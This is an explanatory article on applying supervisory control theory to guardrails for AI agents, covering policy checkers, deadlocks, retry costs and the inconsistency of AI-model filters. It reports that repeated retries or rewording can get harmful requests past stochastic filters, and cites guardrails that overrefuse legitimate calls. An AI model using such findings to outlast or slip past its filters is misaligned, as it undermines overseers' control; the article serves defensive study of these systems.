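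Sometimes a builder can skip the search. The plant must consist of components that share no events, and each component must be able to move from any of its states to any other. Every rule must have the form "this controllable event may happen only while certain other components are in certain states". The builder then draws a dot for each component, and an arrow from X to Y whenever a rule makes an event of X wait for a state of Y. If the arrows never form a loop, and no event has a condition that contradicts itself, the system cannot block.

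The reason is that the components can finish one at a time. A component that no other component waits for can finish first. Whenever it needs the others to be in particular states, they can move into those states because none of them waits for it. Once it has finished, it stays in the same state, and the others finish in the same way.

For example, an agent that maintains a database might be allowed to start a change only with a fresh backup and an open ticket, and to open a ticket only with a fresh backup. If arrows run from each action to what it requires, they go from the change to the backup and the ticket, and from the ticket to the backup. They form no circle, so the agent can always finish. Adding a rule that the agent may make backups only while a ticket is open creates a circle between the backup and the ticket. If the backup is then stale and the ticket is closed, the agent can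 neither make a new backup nor open a ticket.

A circle of arrows shows only that the rules may conflict. If the new rule required a closed ticket for backups, the arrows would be the same, but the agent could make the backup first and then open the ticket. An engineer would therefore run the full method on just the components in the circle and leave out the database. Control engineers have applied this approach to a production line and a road tunnel. Many agent rules already have the form it needs, since they allow a call only under some condition. The original versions of rules A and B fail the test because an update would need the session to both contain the ID and be empty.

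### What current policy checkers look for

Several recent tools check agent policies before use, but their definitions of "conflict" vary. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail whose rules a language model keeps revising in response to feedback. Each rule has a condition and a verdict, either allow or refuse. Before a revision can take effect, a verifier confirms that no two rules with opposite verdicts apply to the same event.

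This check prevents ambiguous policies, but it never treats two refusals as a conflict, so a policy that refuses every event passes. It can also reject harmless combinations, such as a general permission with a narrow exception. Under the veto rule, the exception would take precedence.

VEPA has another safeguard that comes closer to protecting useful work. It keeps a set of events that the current policy judges correctly and measures how many of them a revision would get wrong. A new rule that refuses a refund the current policy correctly allows would score worse. However, VEPA weighs this score against the number of mistakes the revision fixes, so it can still accept a revision that gets some of these events wrong. It also checks only individual past events, not whether a whole task can still finish.

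Some deployed tools can find requests that a policy set would never allow. Amazon Web Services (AWS) controls agents' tool calls with policies in Cedar, its open-source policy language. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example in which one policy permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together they rule out every gold refund, and Cedar's analyser reports the problem.

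*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) explains how this analysis works. The program translates the policies into a logical formula and uses a solver to search for a request that they allow. If the solver finds one, the program returns it as an example. If none exists, the policies deny every request of that kind. Torlak proved with the proof checker Lean that the method misses no such case and raises no false alarms, provided the solver is correct. On eight example applications, a typical query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. The analyses, which also look for redundant policies, found possible mistakes in three of the applications.

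When a builder attaches a policy to an AWS gateway, the analyser checks the entire policy set and rejects the change if it finds an error. Builders can turn this off with a setting that ignores all findings. The gateway hides tools that the policies always deny, so the agent never tries to use them. This is good for security, but a tool denied by mistake won't show up as a series of refusals in the logs.

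Cedar's analysis considers one request at a time. The table compares it with VEPA's test and the backward search on three sets of rules, assuming each request to Cedar includes the session's contents and the record of the ID check.

| Rules | VEPA: opposite verdicts on one event | Cedar: action always denied | Backward search: no way to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original account Rules A and B | Finds nothing | Finds that updates are always denied | Finds a livelock |
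| Three refund rules | Finds nothing | Finds three denied actions, but not that they are the only ways to pay | Finds a deadlock |
| Account rules with a lasting record and Rule C | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Finds a deadlock after r |

In the last row, Cedar's analyser can find an allowable request for every action. The rules allow an update when the session is empty and a check is on record, and they allow clearing the session when no check is on record. However, no permitted run ever reaches either situation.

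*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for coding agents whose policy can be checked over whole runs. The guardrail executes each command in a sandbox, works out its effects from the system calls, and makes them permanent only if the policy allows it. It labels files by how secret and how trustworthy they are, and records the labels of the data the agent has seen. A builder can specify a bad state that must never occur. A language model then writes either a proof that the state can't occur, which Lean checks, or a sequence of actions that leads to it. For a policy with 24 rules, Sistla and colleagues proved seven safety properties that hold for runs of any length.

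A policy that denied everything would also satisfy all seven. One of them establishes that the policy denies every request for administrator rights once the agent has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data. No action in Tether's model removes a label from what the agent has seen, so the ban lasts for the rest of the run and some tasks reach a dead end. An agent that reads an untrusted file and then needs administrator rights to install a package cannot finish, though it could have installed the package first. The restriction may be sensible, but the builder can't learn from the proof which tasks it rules out.

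Something similar happened in Tether's tests. A search through every file on a computer opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents. Tether counted these files as read and blocked the agent's further actions. Such reads accounted for 17 of the 74 false alarms.

Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that a run-time monitor such as Tether can enforce only prefix-closed safety properties, not liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens. A check before deployment doesn't have this limitation. A builder could label "task finished" as the bad state and let Tether search for a way to reach it. Finding one would show that the agent can finish from its starting state, but not that it can finish from every state it might reach. The builder would also have to add task completion to the model, because Tether's security state doesn't change when, for example, the agent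 uploads a report.

Newer policy languages make it more important to check whole runs. According to AWS, builders now write policies for its agent gateway in Dogwood, a Cedar-compatible language. Dogwood policies can depend on earlier events in a session and on scores from other guardrails. Sistla and colleagues compared policy tools and listed Cedar's checks as limited to single actions and Dogwood as having no proofs about whole runs.

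Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check directly whether a task can finish, but for one plan at a time. Their tool extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence in which a language model writes a plan as a short program before the agent handles any untrusted data. CaMeLoT turns this program into a finite-state model and tests it against formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements about possible runs. In this notation, the nonblocking property is

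AG EF done,

which means that at every point of every run, some continuation leads to "done". CaMeLoT's formulas include two close relatives:

- AF done: every run eventually reaches "done".
- AG (a ⇒ EF b): whenever the agent calls a, it can still go on to call b.

AF done is stricter than nonblocking because a loop that could continue forever violates AF done, even if the agent can leave at any time. The formula with a and b is more limited because it checks only the points where the agent calls a.

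Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, with one bad plan for each rule. One rule required the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. CaMeLoT caught all seven bad plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL that only tracked untrusted data caught one. When a plan fails the check, CaMeLoT describes the run that breaks the rule to the language model, which then tries to repair the plan.

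Checking a plan against the rules doesn't check the rules against each other. With the original account rules, every plan that included an update would fail. The model would keep revising until it used up its repair attempts, and the failure would not show whether the planner or the rules had caused it.

A plan that passes CaMeLoT's check can still be refused later. Some of CaMeL's policies depend on facts available only at run time, such as who can read a shared file, and CaMeLoT's model leaves these out. Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on 97 benchmark tasks with no attacks. Sixteen tasks succeeded under only one system, mostly because CaMeL refused something based on such run-time facts.

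### The inputs: a workflow model and a task list

A conflict check needs two inputs besides the rules. One is a workflow model, which serves as the plant. Builders can generate part of this model automatically. AWS, for example, derives a formal list of tools and their parameters from the tools' descriptions. But a tool's description may omit the fact that clearing a session also erases the record of an ID check, and without that detail the conflict check would miss the conflict between Rules A and B.

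Mistakes in the model are harder to guard against when checking for completion than when checking for safety. Including too many possible runs is cautious for safety, because if none of them leads to harm, none of the real ones does either. For completion, an imaginary run may be the only one that finishes, and a stack that blocks will then pass the check. CaMeLoT, for example, ignores the conditions on branches and loops and treats every branch as possible, so a formula such as EF b might hold only because of a branch that the real program never takes. Leaving out too many runs is no safer, since one of them could contain the dead end. Tests with benign traffic avoid modelling errors, but they find only the dead ends that the test cases happen to reach.

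The other input is a list of tasks that must remain possible. Each task, like escalation, needs its own colour. Tasks should not be defined too narrowly. In the refund example, the task should be "pay the customer", with any of the three payment methods as a valid ending. If each method were a separate task, the check would raise an alarm as soon as one rule forbade one method, even though the agent could still pay.

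Language models can help write this list. CaMeLoT can use one to extract requirements from a user's request. For a request to check recent transactions and change the password if anything looks suspicious, the requirement is that the agent can still change the password after the check. The model chooses from a fixed set of requirement types, and ordinary code turns its choices into formulas. For 85 of the 97 benchmark tasks, the extracted requirements named exactly the right tools for making changes.

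That method starts from a request someone has already made. Before deployment there are no requests to start from, so a person has to list the tasks the stack must always leave possible, including rare ones such as recovering a locked account. If a task is missing from the list, a new rule can make it impossible and the check will still pass.

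## What does the theory find when applied to an agent that releases software?

Gu and Zhu apply the theory to an agent that writes a software patch and releases it. The agent plans the patch, runs the tests and a security scan in either order, and asks a human reviewer for approval. If the reviewer approves, the agent can start a rollout, which puts the new version into production. An incident can freeze all releases at any moment, and nothing may go live during a freeze.

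Gu and Zhu compute a supervisor from a model of the workflow, rather than checking rules that someone has already written. Control engineers call this synthesis. For one realistic version of the workflow, the computation shows that no safe supervisor can ever let a release go live.

### Approvals and budgets that run out

The model is a Petri net, a diagram made up of places, which hold marks, and transitions, which move them. A transition can fire only if every place with an arrow into it holds enough marks. Firing uses up those marks and puts new ones in the places that the transition's outgoing arrows lead to. The state of the net is the number of marks in each place.

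In the release net, a mark can stand for an approval. The reviewer's decision adds a mark to the place "approved", and starting a rollout removes one. At any time,

unspent approvals = approvals at the start + approvals given − rollouts started.

A place cannot hold fewer than zero marks, so each rollout needs its own approval. If the software recorded only "approved: yes", an agent could keep reusing the same approval.

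For each precondition, the modeller decides whether an action uses up the mark or only checks that it is there. Starting a rollout uses up the approval and a slot in the release schedule, but only checks that no freeze is in force. Marks can also carry data. If an approval carries a digital fingerprint of the approved files, the agent cannot use it to release different files.

A finite automaton could also count approvals, but it needs a separate state for each possible number, so its designer has to choose a maximum in advance. A single place in a Petri net can hold any number of marks.

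After Gu and Zhu's gate has identified a tool call and validated its arguments, two easily confused checks remain: whether the necessary marks are present, and whether the supervisor permits the call. If the agent tries to start a rollout without an approval, the call fails because a necessary mark is missing. If it tries to publish a finished rollout during a freeze, the marks are all present and only the supervisor blocks the call. In the final version of the release net, this is the only otherwise possible action that the supervisor blocks.

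Neither check depends on how the agent words its request, so a persuasive argument makes no difference. The checks also don't examine what the patch does, so a patch with a hidden back door would pass both. The validator, the tests and the reviewer would have to catch it.

Budgets work the same way. A place starts with, say, ten marks, and each tool call uses one. This rule refuses only calls that would exceed the budget, so it is maximally permissive for its own constraint. But Gu and Zhu point out that it can still cause blocking, because the budget may run out before the task ends.

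Suppose a task needs six calls and the agent has a budget of ten. The agent can use four calls to look around. The budget rule would also allow a fifth, since six marks are left, but that would leave only five marks for the six necessary calls. A nonblocking supervisor has to refuse the fifth call, even though the budget is more than half full. To do so, it must consider what the rest of the task requires, which the budget rule does not.

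### Computing the supervisor

Approvals and budgets are easy to enforce because only the agent's own actions spend them. A freeze is harder, since an incident can start one after the agent has already committed to something. The supervisor therefore has to refuse some actions that are harmless in themselves but could lead to harm that it can no longer prevent. Gu and Zhu find these actions with a standard procedure:

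1. List all reachable states and remove the forbidden ones.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state. Repeat this until there are no more such states.
3. Remove every state from which the system cannot reach completion by way of the remaining states.
4. Go back to step 2, because the states removed in step 3 may have made others unsafe to keep. Stop when neither step removes anything.

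The supervisor then allows a controllable event exactly when it leads to one of the remaining states. If the starting state is among them, this supervisor is safe, nonblocking and maximally permissive. Otherwise, no safe nonblocking supervisor exists.

To see why, take any safe nonblocking supervisor and the set of states the system can reach under it. None of these states is forbidden. No uncontrollable event leads out of the set, because the supervisor cannot prevent such an event, so the state it leads to is also reachable. From each state in the set, the system can finish without leaving the set. So neither step 2 nor step 3 removes any of these states, and the computed supervisor allows everything the first one allows.

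The computation happens before deployment, and in the worst case its running time grows with the number of transitions times the square of the number of states. While the agent runs, the supervisor only has to look up the current state in a table.

### Five versions of the release workflow

Gu and Zhu run this procedure on five versions of the workflow. The full net has 20 places and 18 transitions, but it has few reachable states because there is only one task, one reviewer and one release slot.

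| Version | Reachable states | Left after the safety steps | Left at the end | Reached under the supervisor | Can a release go live? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The supervisor can stop a started rollout from completing, and freezes never end | 27 | 26 | 22 | 20 | No |
| 2. As version 1, but the agent can abort a rollout caught by a freeze | 28 | 27 | 25 | 20 | No |
| 3. As version 2, but freezes can end | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 | Yes |
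| 4. As version 3, but the supervisor cannot stop a started rollout from completing | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | No |
| 5. As version 4, but publishing is a separate step that the supervisor can refuse | 32 | 30 | 30 | 30 | Yes |

In the first version, freezes never end, so a run gets stuck if a freeze begins after an approval but before the agent starts the rollout. An incident can follow any approval, so the supervisor has to prevent all approvals. Letting the agent abort a rollout doesn't help, because the rollout hasn't started yet. Once freezes can end, the agent can wait, and every safe state has a way to finish.

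The third version works only because it unrealistically assumes that the supervisor can refuse to let a rollout complete. In practice, the deployment infrastructure completes a started rollout without further action from the agent. The fourth version corrects this assumption, and releases become impossible again.

The state counts show how this happens. Of the 30 states, 20 occur before any approval or in runs that ended without one. The other ten cover five situations, each counted once with a freeze and once without: approved, rollout under way, live, aborted, and published in violation of a freeze.

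- The two states with a forbidden release go first, which leaves 28.
- A rollout under way during a freeze may complete by itself and go live, so this state goes too. The agent could abort the rollout, but the supervisor cannot force it to, and the rollout may complete first.
- A rollout under way without a freeze is one incident away from the state just removed. That leaves 26 states, and none of them has a rollout under way.
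- The two approved states are safe, but the only way forward from them is to start a rollout. They can no longer lead to completion, so 24 states remain.

In this version, no safe supervisor can permit a deployment, even if the supervisor is allowed to block. The procedure does not remove the four "live" and "aborted" states, but no permitted action leads to them, so the agent can reach only the other 20.

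The computed supervisor avoids useless approvals by preventing the reviewer from approving anything. It can do this only because the model treats the reviewer's decision and the verdict on the tests and scan as controllable, which in reality they are not. When Gu and Zhu make both uncontrollable, the removals continue backwards through the workflow. The agent must not ask for a review, because the reviewer might approve. A patch that passes its checks would then be stuck, so the agent must not run the checks either. Only six states remain, all of them already finished. The starting state is not among them, so no safe nonblocking supervisor exists.

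Making the reviewer's decision controllable gives a more informative result for the fourth version than the one in the table. The supervisor then counts as safe, nonblocking and maximally permissive, although it never lets the agent release anything. It passes because a failed check or a rejected review also counts as a way to finish. Gu and Zhu catch the problem by separately checking whether any reachable state has a live release. Adding a colour for "release is live" would build this test into the requirements.

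The fifth version fixes the problem by splitting the rollout in two. The infrastructure still completes the first part by itself, but this only prepares the new version. Users get it when the agent takes a separate publish step, which the supervisor can refuse. If a freeze begins between the two steps, the prepared version stays unpublished until the freeze ends. All 30 safe states can now lead to completion, even when the reviewer's decision and the verdict on the checks are uncontrollable.

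The trouble in the fourth version came from the deployment mechanism, which provided no way to stop a release once it had started. There were no contradictory guardrails, since a single supervisor enforced one reasonable safety rule. Loosening the supervisor would have made the system unsafe, and rewriting it in any other way would not have helped.

The workflow is small enough that an experienced release engineer might have noticed this without any mathematics. But the procedure also proves that no better supervisor exists. The order in which it removes states points to the cause, because the first states it removes after the forbidden ones are those with a rollout under way.

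### What retries cost

Each time an agent retries after a refusal, it must call the language model again. Gu and Zhu show that a maximally permissive supervisor can therefore lead to many more calls than a stricter one.

In their example, an agent can finish a task directly or by a detour. The detour itself is safe, but it leads to a state in which the agent may propose a forbidden step. For instance, the agent might open an administrator console it doesn't need and then try to run a forbidden command. Let a be the probability that the agent proposes the detour at the start, and b the probability that, after taking it, the agent proposes the forbidden step instead of the permitted one that finishes the task.

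The maximally permissive supervisor allows the detour, since it is safe. The first call always succeeds. With probability a the agent is then on the detour, where it needs an average of 1/(1 − b) calls before it proposes the permitted step. The expected number of calls is

1 + a/(1 − b).

A stricter supervisor refuses the detour. The agent then repeats its attempts at the start until it proposes the direct route, which takes an average of

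1/(1 − a)

calls. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, the maximally permissive supervisor needs 51 calls and the stricter one needs 2. As b approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit. The stricter supervisor is cheaper whenever b is greater than a.

A real agent usually has a limited number of calls, so the difference affects how often tasks fail. With a limit of N calls, the agent fails under the maximally permissive supervisor if it takes the detour and then proposes the forbidden step on every remaining call, which has probability abᴺ⁻¹. Under the stricter supervisor, the agent fails only if it proposes the detour on all N calls, which has probability aᴺ. For the same a and b and a limit of 20 calls, these probabilities are about 41 percent and one in a million.

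Both supervisors are nonblocking, so a check for blocking would not distinguish them. It would also wrongly suggest that the more permissive one is better for getting work done.

Gu and Zhu then work out which safe steps a supervisor should refuse to keep the total cost as low as possible. Let J(s) be the lowest expected number of further calls needed to finish from state s. An accepted proposal and a refused one both cost one call, so the only thing that matters is where the agent ends up. The supervisor should allow a safe step from s to s′ exactly when

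J(s′) ≤ J(s).

In the example, J is 2 at the start and 100 on the detour, so the supervisor should refuse the detour. If several supervisors tie for the lowest cost, this rule gives the most permissive one.

The rule needs an estimate of how likely the agent is to propose each step. A wrong estimate can't make the supervisor unsafe, because the rule only adds refusals to a supervisor that is already safe. But the agent may need many more calls to finish. Suppose the true values are a = 0.99 and b = 0.01, so the agent nearly always takes the detour and nearly always behaves well there. If the builder estimates a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, the rule selects the stricter supervisor, and the agent needs an average of 100 calls to finish, compared with 2 under the maximally permissive supervisor.

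The release agent is a less extreme case. It can run the tests or the scan first, and either order is safe. Suppose that when it has run only the tests, it asks to deploy with probability h. Each such request fails because an approval is missing, which wastes a call. The supervisor can prevent this by refusing the tests until the scan is done, but then it also refuses agents that try to start with the tests.

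In Gu and Zhu's model, forcing the scan to go first pays off when

1/(1 − h) − 1/0.85 > 1/0.425.

Suppose the agent proposes the tests first. If the supervisor accepts, the agent then needs an average of 1/(1 − h) calls to get to the scan. In the opposite order, it would need an average of 1/0.85 calls to get from the scan to the tests. The left side is therefore the average number of calls saved by doing the scan first. The right side is the average number of refusals before the agent gives up on the tests and proposes the scan. The two sides are equal at h = 43/60, or about 0.72.

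At h = 0.9, early requests cause an average of 4.4 extra refusals per release if the order is free and 1.2 if the scan has to go first. At h = 0.98, the averages are 24.4 and 1.2. If the agent is equally likely to ask too early after either check, forcing an order has no benefit and the supervisor leaves the order free.

In these calculations, an aborted release is penalized no more than a successful one. Gu and Zhu also add a penalty for aborting, which has no effect until it exceeds the penalty for about 6.3 refused calls. Above that, the supervisor stops the agent from aborting and makes it wait for the freeze to end.

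### How real agents respond to refusals

All these cost results assume that the agent is stationary, meaning its probabilities depend only on the current state of the workflow. After a refusal, it chooses again with the same probabilities. Gu and Zhu acknowledge that a real agent may instead adapt, repeat the same call every time or abandon the task. The probabilities in their release example are illustrative, not measured from an agent.

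In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do after a refusal. They ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on simulated customer-service tasks behind a guardrail that checks each tool call against formal rules. When the guardrail reported only that a call had not run, the models made 983 blocked calls for 620 different actions, or about 1.6 attempts per action. The most persistent model made 271 blocked calls for 141 actions, or about 1.9 per action.

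If each attempt had the same chance of repeating the forbidden step, an average of 1.6 would correspond to a b of about 0.4. This comparison is crude, because an agent may drop an action or return to it much later, but it suggests that a value like 0.99 is far from typical and that the maximally permissive supervisor will often be a reasonable choice.

But averages can hide extreme cases. *MENTOR* describes a run in which a guardrail based on a language model refused 50 calls in a row. The agent was supposed to book a flight, and the guardrail wrongly required it to get the user's confirmation first. The agent cycled through the same three lookups until it reached its limit. The guardrail was a bigger problem than the agent's persistence, because it refused even calls that only read information.

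In another task, the user wanted a business-class seat, which the travel policy did not allow. A rule-based guardrail refused the booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in five runs the agent never booked anything. The system was not blocked at that point, because an economy seat was permitted throughout, but the agent did not find that option.

Gu and Zhu prove that, in their model, a stationary agent under a nonblocking supervisor finishes with probability one if it has unlimited calls and some chance of proposing every permitted step, and the environment has some chance of producing every possible event. But an agent with a limit of 40 calls and a one-in-a-thousand chance of proposing the right step will usually fail.

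Explanations change what agents do next, which is evidence against the stationary model. When Sankar and colleagues' guardrail also returned the violated rule and a hint, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The share of refused actions that agents later carried out after meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5 to 9.1 percent. MENTOR goes further and suggests a specific permitted call that makes progress. It finds such calls with a method closely related to Gu and Zhu's. Before the agent starts, MENTOR identifies the points in the workflow from which the agent can still reach a compliant ending, whatever the tools return.

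Gu and Zhu's cost results, by contrast, require that the supervisor not show the agent which steps it permits. Otherwise the agent's proposals would depend on the supervisor, and the formulas would no longer apply. Gu and Zhu also give a security reason, which is that an attacker who has planted instructions could learn all at once what the refusals would otherwise reveal one at a time. But the measurements suggest that telling the agent more helps it get legitimate work done. A builder could withhold the information only for the few actions where the pattern of refusals is itself sensitive.

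Estimating a and b is also hard. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that records of an agent running without a guardrail are not enough, even together with the guardrail's exact error rates. The proof compares two agents that behave identically when nothing stops them, so their records are the same. After a refusal, one ends the task safely and the other proposes a new violation, so the cost of guarding them differs. To estimate b, a builder therefore has to run the agent with the supervisor switched on.

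Under the stationary assumption in Gu and Zhu's model, a supervisor that tracks past refusals can't do better than one that uses only the current state of the workflow. But Ray calculates a two-step example in which the guardrail receives only a fallible risk score for each action. With risk limited to 5 percent, the best guardrail with full memory has an expected cost of 0.551, compared with 0.863 for the best one that uses only the current score and the time. Counting an agent's recent refusals may therefore help when the guardrail can't observe the true state.

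### From the model to the running system

The safety guarantee holds for any sequence of proposals, however the agent responds to refusals, but it depends on a faithful model and on every action and outside event passing through the gate. Freezes are a weak point because if the report of an incident arrives late, the supervisor may allow a release that it should have refused. The software won't detect the mistake, because the model allows a new incident at any time. Gu and Zhu suggest checking the current status with the system that declares freezes before allowing a release.

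The guarantee doesn't cover whether the agent finishes its task. If its credentials have expired, for instance, the publish step fails. Nothing unsafe happens, but the agent is stuck, even though the model includes a way to finish from that state.

The example is also very small. Real workflows involve many files, users and approvals. If marks carry data, the number of states can grow exponentially. Gu and Zhu leave three topics to future work: methods for large nets, agents whose proposals depend on their history, and supervisors that can see only part of the state.

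## Does the theory still hold when the filters are AI models?

Gu and Zhu do not analyse one part of their gate, the validator, which checks the content of a call. In many stacks an AI model does that job, and AI models also do most of the filtering of prompts and replies. Supervisory control makes three assumptions that such filters may not meet: the possible events can be listed in advance, the same history always gets the same verdict, and a supervisor only prevents events.

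A builder can list tool calls, because each has a name and a fixed set of arguments, but a message can be any text. Gu and Zhu suggest representing an email in the formal model only by its class, such as "invoice" or "complaint". If an AI classifier picks the wrong class, the theorems still hold for the formal model, but that model describes an email the agent never received.

The assumption that filters only prevent events is easier to relax. Some filters rewrite a text instead of refusing it, for example by deleting names. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) note in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that monitors that can suppress or insert actions enforce more policies than monitors that can only stop a program. A builder can model a rewrite as one more event in the plant, but the order of the filters then matters, which it doesn't under the veto rule. Suppose one filter refuses reports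 that don't name their sources, and another deletes all personal names. If the source filter runs first, a report that names its sources passes and then goes out without them, but if it runs last, it refuses the same report because the names are already gone.

The theory's assumption of fixed verdicts is the biggest problem when the filters are AI models. Formal rules meet this assumption, and AWS chose Cedar partly because it always gives the same decision on identical requests. But an AI classifier's verdict can change with the wording or surrounding text, or for no visible reason.

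### Wording and context

A filter that becomes stricter once the agent has read a secret file is still an ordinary supervisor, because reading the file is an event in the formal model. The theory can fail when a filter's verdict depends on details that the formal model leaves out.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harmless background text changes a guardrail's verdict. Many AI systems look up documents related to a question and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The researchers gave five AI guardrails 6,795 harmful requests from seven benchmarks, once alone and once with five Wikipedia paragraphs added to each request. The paragraphs did not change what the user was asking for, so a reliable guardrail would have given the same verdict both times.

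The input guardrails changed their verdict on an average of 10.9 percent of requests, ranging from 3 to 24 percent. For output guardrails, She and colleagues kept the model's reply the same and changed only whether the guardrail saw the documents along with the question. Across about 54,000 replies, 8.4 percent of verdicts changed. Most changes were for the worse. On harmful requests, 72 percent of the input guardrails' changes turned a correct refusal into a wrong approval.

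A single document was enough to cause most of the changed verdicts, and randomly chosen documents also changed many. Asking one guardrail to reason longer reduced its rate of changed verdicts by only about 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents usually reduced the number of changes, but for four of the five input guardrails, a larger share of the remaining changes were mistakes.

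She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 safe requests designed to provoke overrefusal, and the input guardrails changed their verdict on about 14 percent when harmless documents were added. Two thirds of these changes corrected a wrong refusal, probably because encyclopedia text makes a prompt look harmless. The rest were new mistakes, so very roughly one safe request in twenty was refused only because of the added documents.

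Rewording has a similar effect. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model paraphrase chatbot replies and compared the scores that six guard models gave each version. When a guard rated the original reply safe with high confidence, a paraphrase changed the verdict in less than 1 percent of cases. When its confidence was low, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict in 24 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the guard. When it rated the reply unsafe with high confidence, the range was 36 to 75 percent, though the round figures suggest that few replies fell into this group.

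In one of their examples, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Used as an output filter in a stack, this guard would block the second refusal. An agent that had correctly stopped might then be unable to tell the user that it had stopped.

These results mean that two runs with the same events in the model can get different verdicts in reality, so a faithful model has to allow both.

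### Retries turn deadlock into delay

If a filter's verdicts are random, "refused" no longer means "impossible". Suppose a legitimate request passes each try with probability p, and the tries are independent. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the request passes within n tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For any p above zero, this probability approaches 1 as n grows. A case that would deadlock under a fixed rule is instead delayed by an average of 1/p tries, which cost money just as the release agent's retries do.

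Retries matter even more in long tasks. If a task needs forty calls and each try passes with probability 0.9, an agent with one try per call completes 1.5 percent of runs. With three tries per call, it completes 96 percent.

But the formula also applies to requests the filter should refuse. The table compares a legitimate request that passes half the time with a harmful one that passes one time in a hundred.

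| Tries allowed | Legitimate request gets through (p = 0.5) | Harmful request gets through (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% |

Retries mostly help legitimate requests at first, then harmful ones. With unlimited retries, both eventually get through, so the filter only slows an attacker down. A small limit is a reasonable compromise if the attempts are independent. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, escalates after three refusals in a row.

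### Why another try often gets the same verdict

Repeated tries of the same request usually aren't independent when the filter is an AI model. Suppose a filter passes 90 percent of legitimate requests. If every request has an independent 90 percent chance on each try, 99.9 percent pass within three tries. But the filter might instead pass the same 90 percent every time and block the rest. Its average pass rate would be the same, but retrying the blocked requests would not help.

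Real filters fall between these extremes. If P is the pass probability of a randomly chosen request, the share of requests that pass within n tries is the average of 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. Because (1 − x)ⁿ is a convex function of x, putting the average of P into the retry formula never underestimates this share, and it overestimates the share whenever n is at least 2 and P varies between requests.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much trained refusals vary by running 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small open models. The runs used different random seeds and temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the prompts received more than one of the labels "refuse", "partial" and "comply" across the 20 runs. The variation was concentrated in borderline subjects. For 89 percent of the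 requests about copyrighted text, fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, while no request about self-harm was that unstable. Some of the variation came from the AI judge that assigned the labels.

AI models that grade other models' answers show the same pattern. They aren't guardrails, but they also give a verdict on a text.

- *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports eight verdicts on each of 774 cases. All eight agreed in 91 percent of them.
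- In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a judge at temperature 0 gave the same verdict ten times on 40 of 50 items. On the other ten, two runs disagreed about a third of the time.
- Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two models compare pairs of similarly good answers 50 times. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts went against the majority, but on about a third of the questions no verdict did.

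At temperature 0 a model always picks the most likely word, but its output can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so the same text can get a slightly different score depending on how busy the server is.

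A small difference in score changes the verdict only if the score is near the threshold. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the verdict of one judge that gives probabilities changed across five passes only on items with an average probability within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold.

Retrying is reasonable when a request is near the threshold, but repeating the same text is almost useless when the filter misclassifies it with high confidence, and the agent is then as stuck as it would be under a fixed rule. The flight-booking agent from the previous section, which met 50 refusals in a row, was probably in this position. If each call had independently had even a 10 percent chance of passing, the probability of 50 straight refusals would have been about 0.5 percent. Pinneri and Louizos's results suggest that rewording gives the agent a better chance, but attackers can also reword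 their requests.

This also limits Gu and Zhu's result that an agent with unlimited calls eventually finishes under a nonblocking supervisor. A builder could model a classifier's verdict as an outside event, but the result would then apply only if the verdict on each retry were drawn independently of earlier verdicts.

### A theorem about perfect filters

Better training can make a filter more consistent and more accurate. Amer and colleagues ask whether it could ever make a filter perfect.

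In their model, a policy is a set X of forbidden texts. A guard is any program that takes a prompt and a reply, always finishes, and either passes or blocks the reply. It is exact if it blocks every forbidden reply and passes every permitted one. The policy is decidable if some algorithm can determine, for every text, whether it is in X. Amer and colleagues assume that the language model can produce every finite text, and prove two results:

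1. An exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.
2. If the policy is undecidable, every guard gives infinitely many wrong verdicts, and every guard that stops all forbidden texts also refuses infinitely many permitted ones.

One direction of the first result is simple, since a guard can run the algorithm that decides X. For the other direction, suppose an exact guard exists. To find out whether a text w is in X, someone can run the language model on every combination of prompt and random seed until it produces w. This search always ends, because the model can produce every text. They then give w and the prompt that produced it to the guard, which returns the correct verdict. The search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides X.

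The second result follows from the first. If a guard gave only finitely many wrong verdicts in this procedure, a programmer could correct them with a lookup table, which would make the policy decidable after all. A guard that stops every forbidden text can err only by refusing permitted texts, so it must refuse infinitely many of them.

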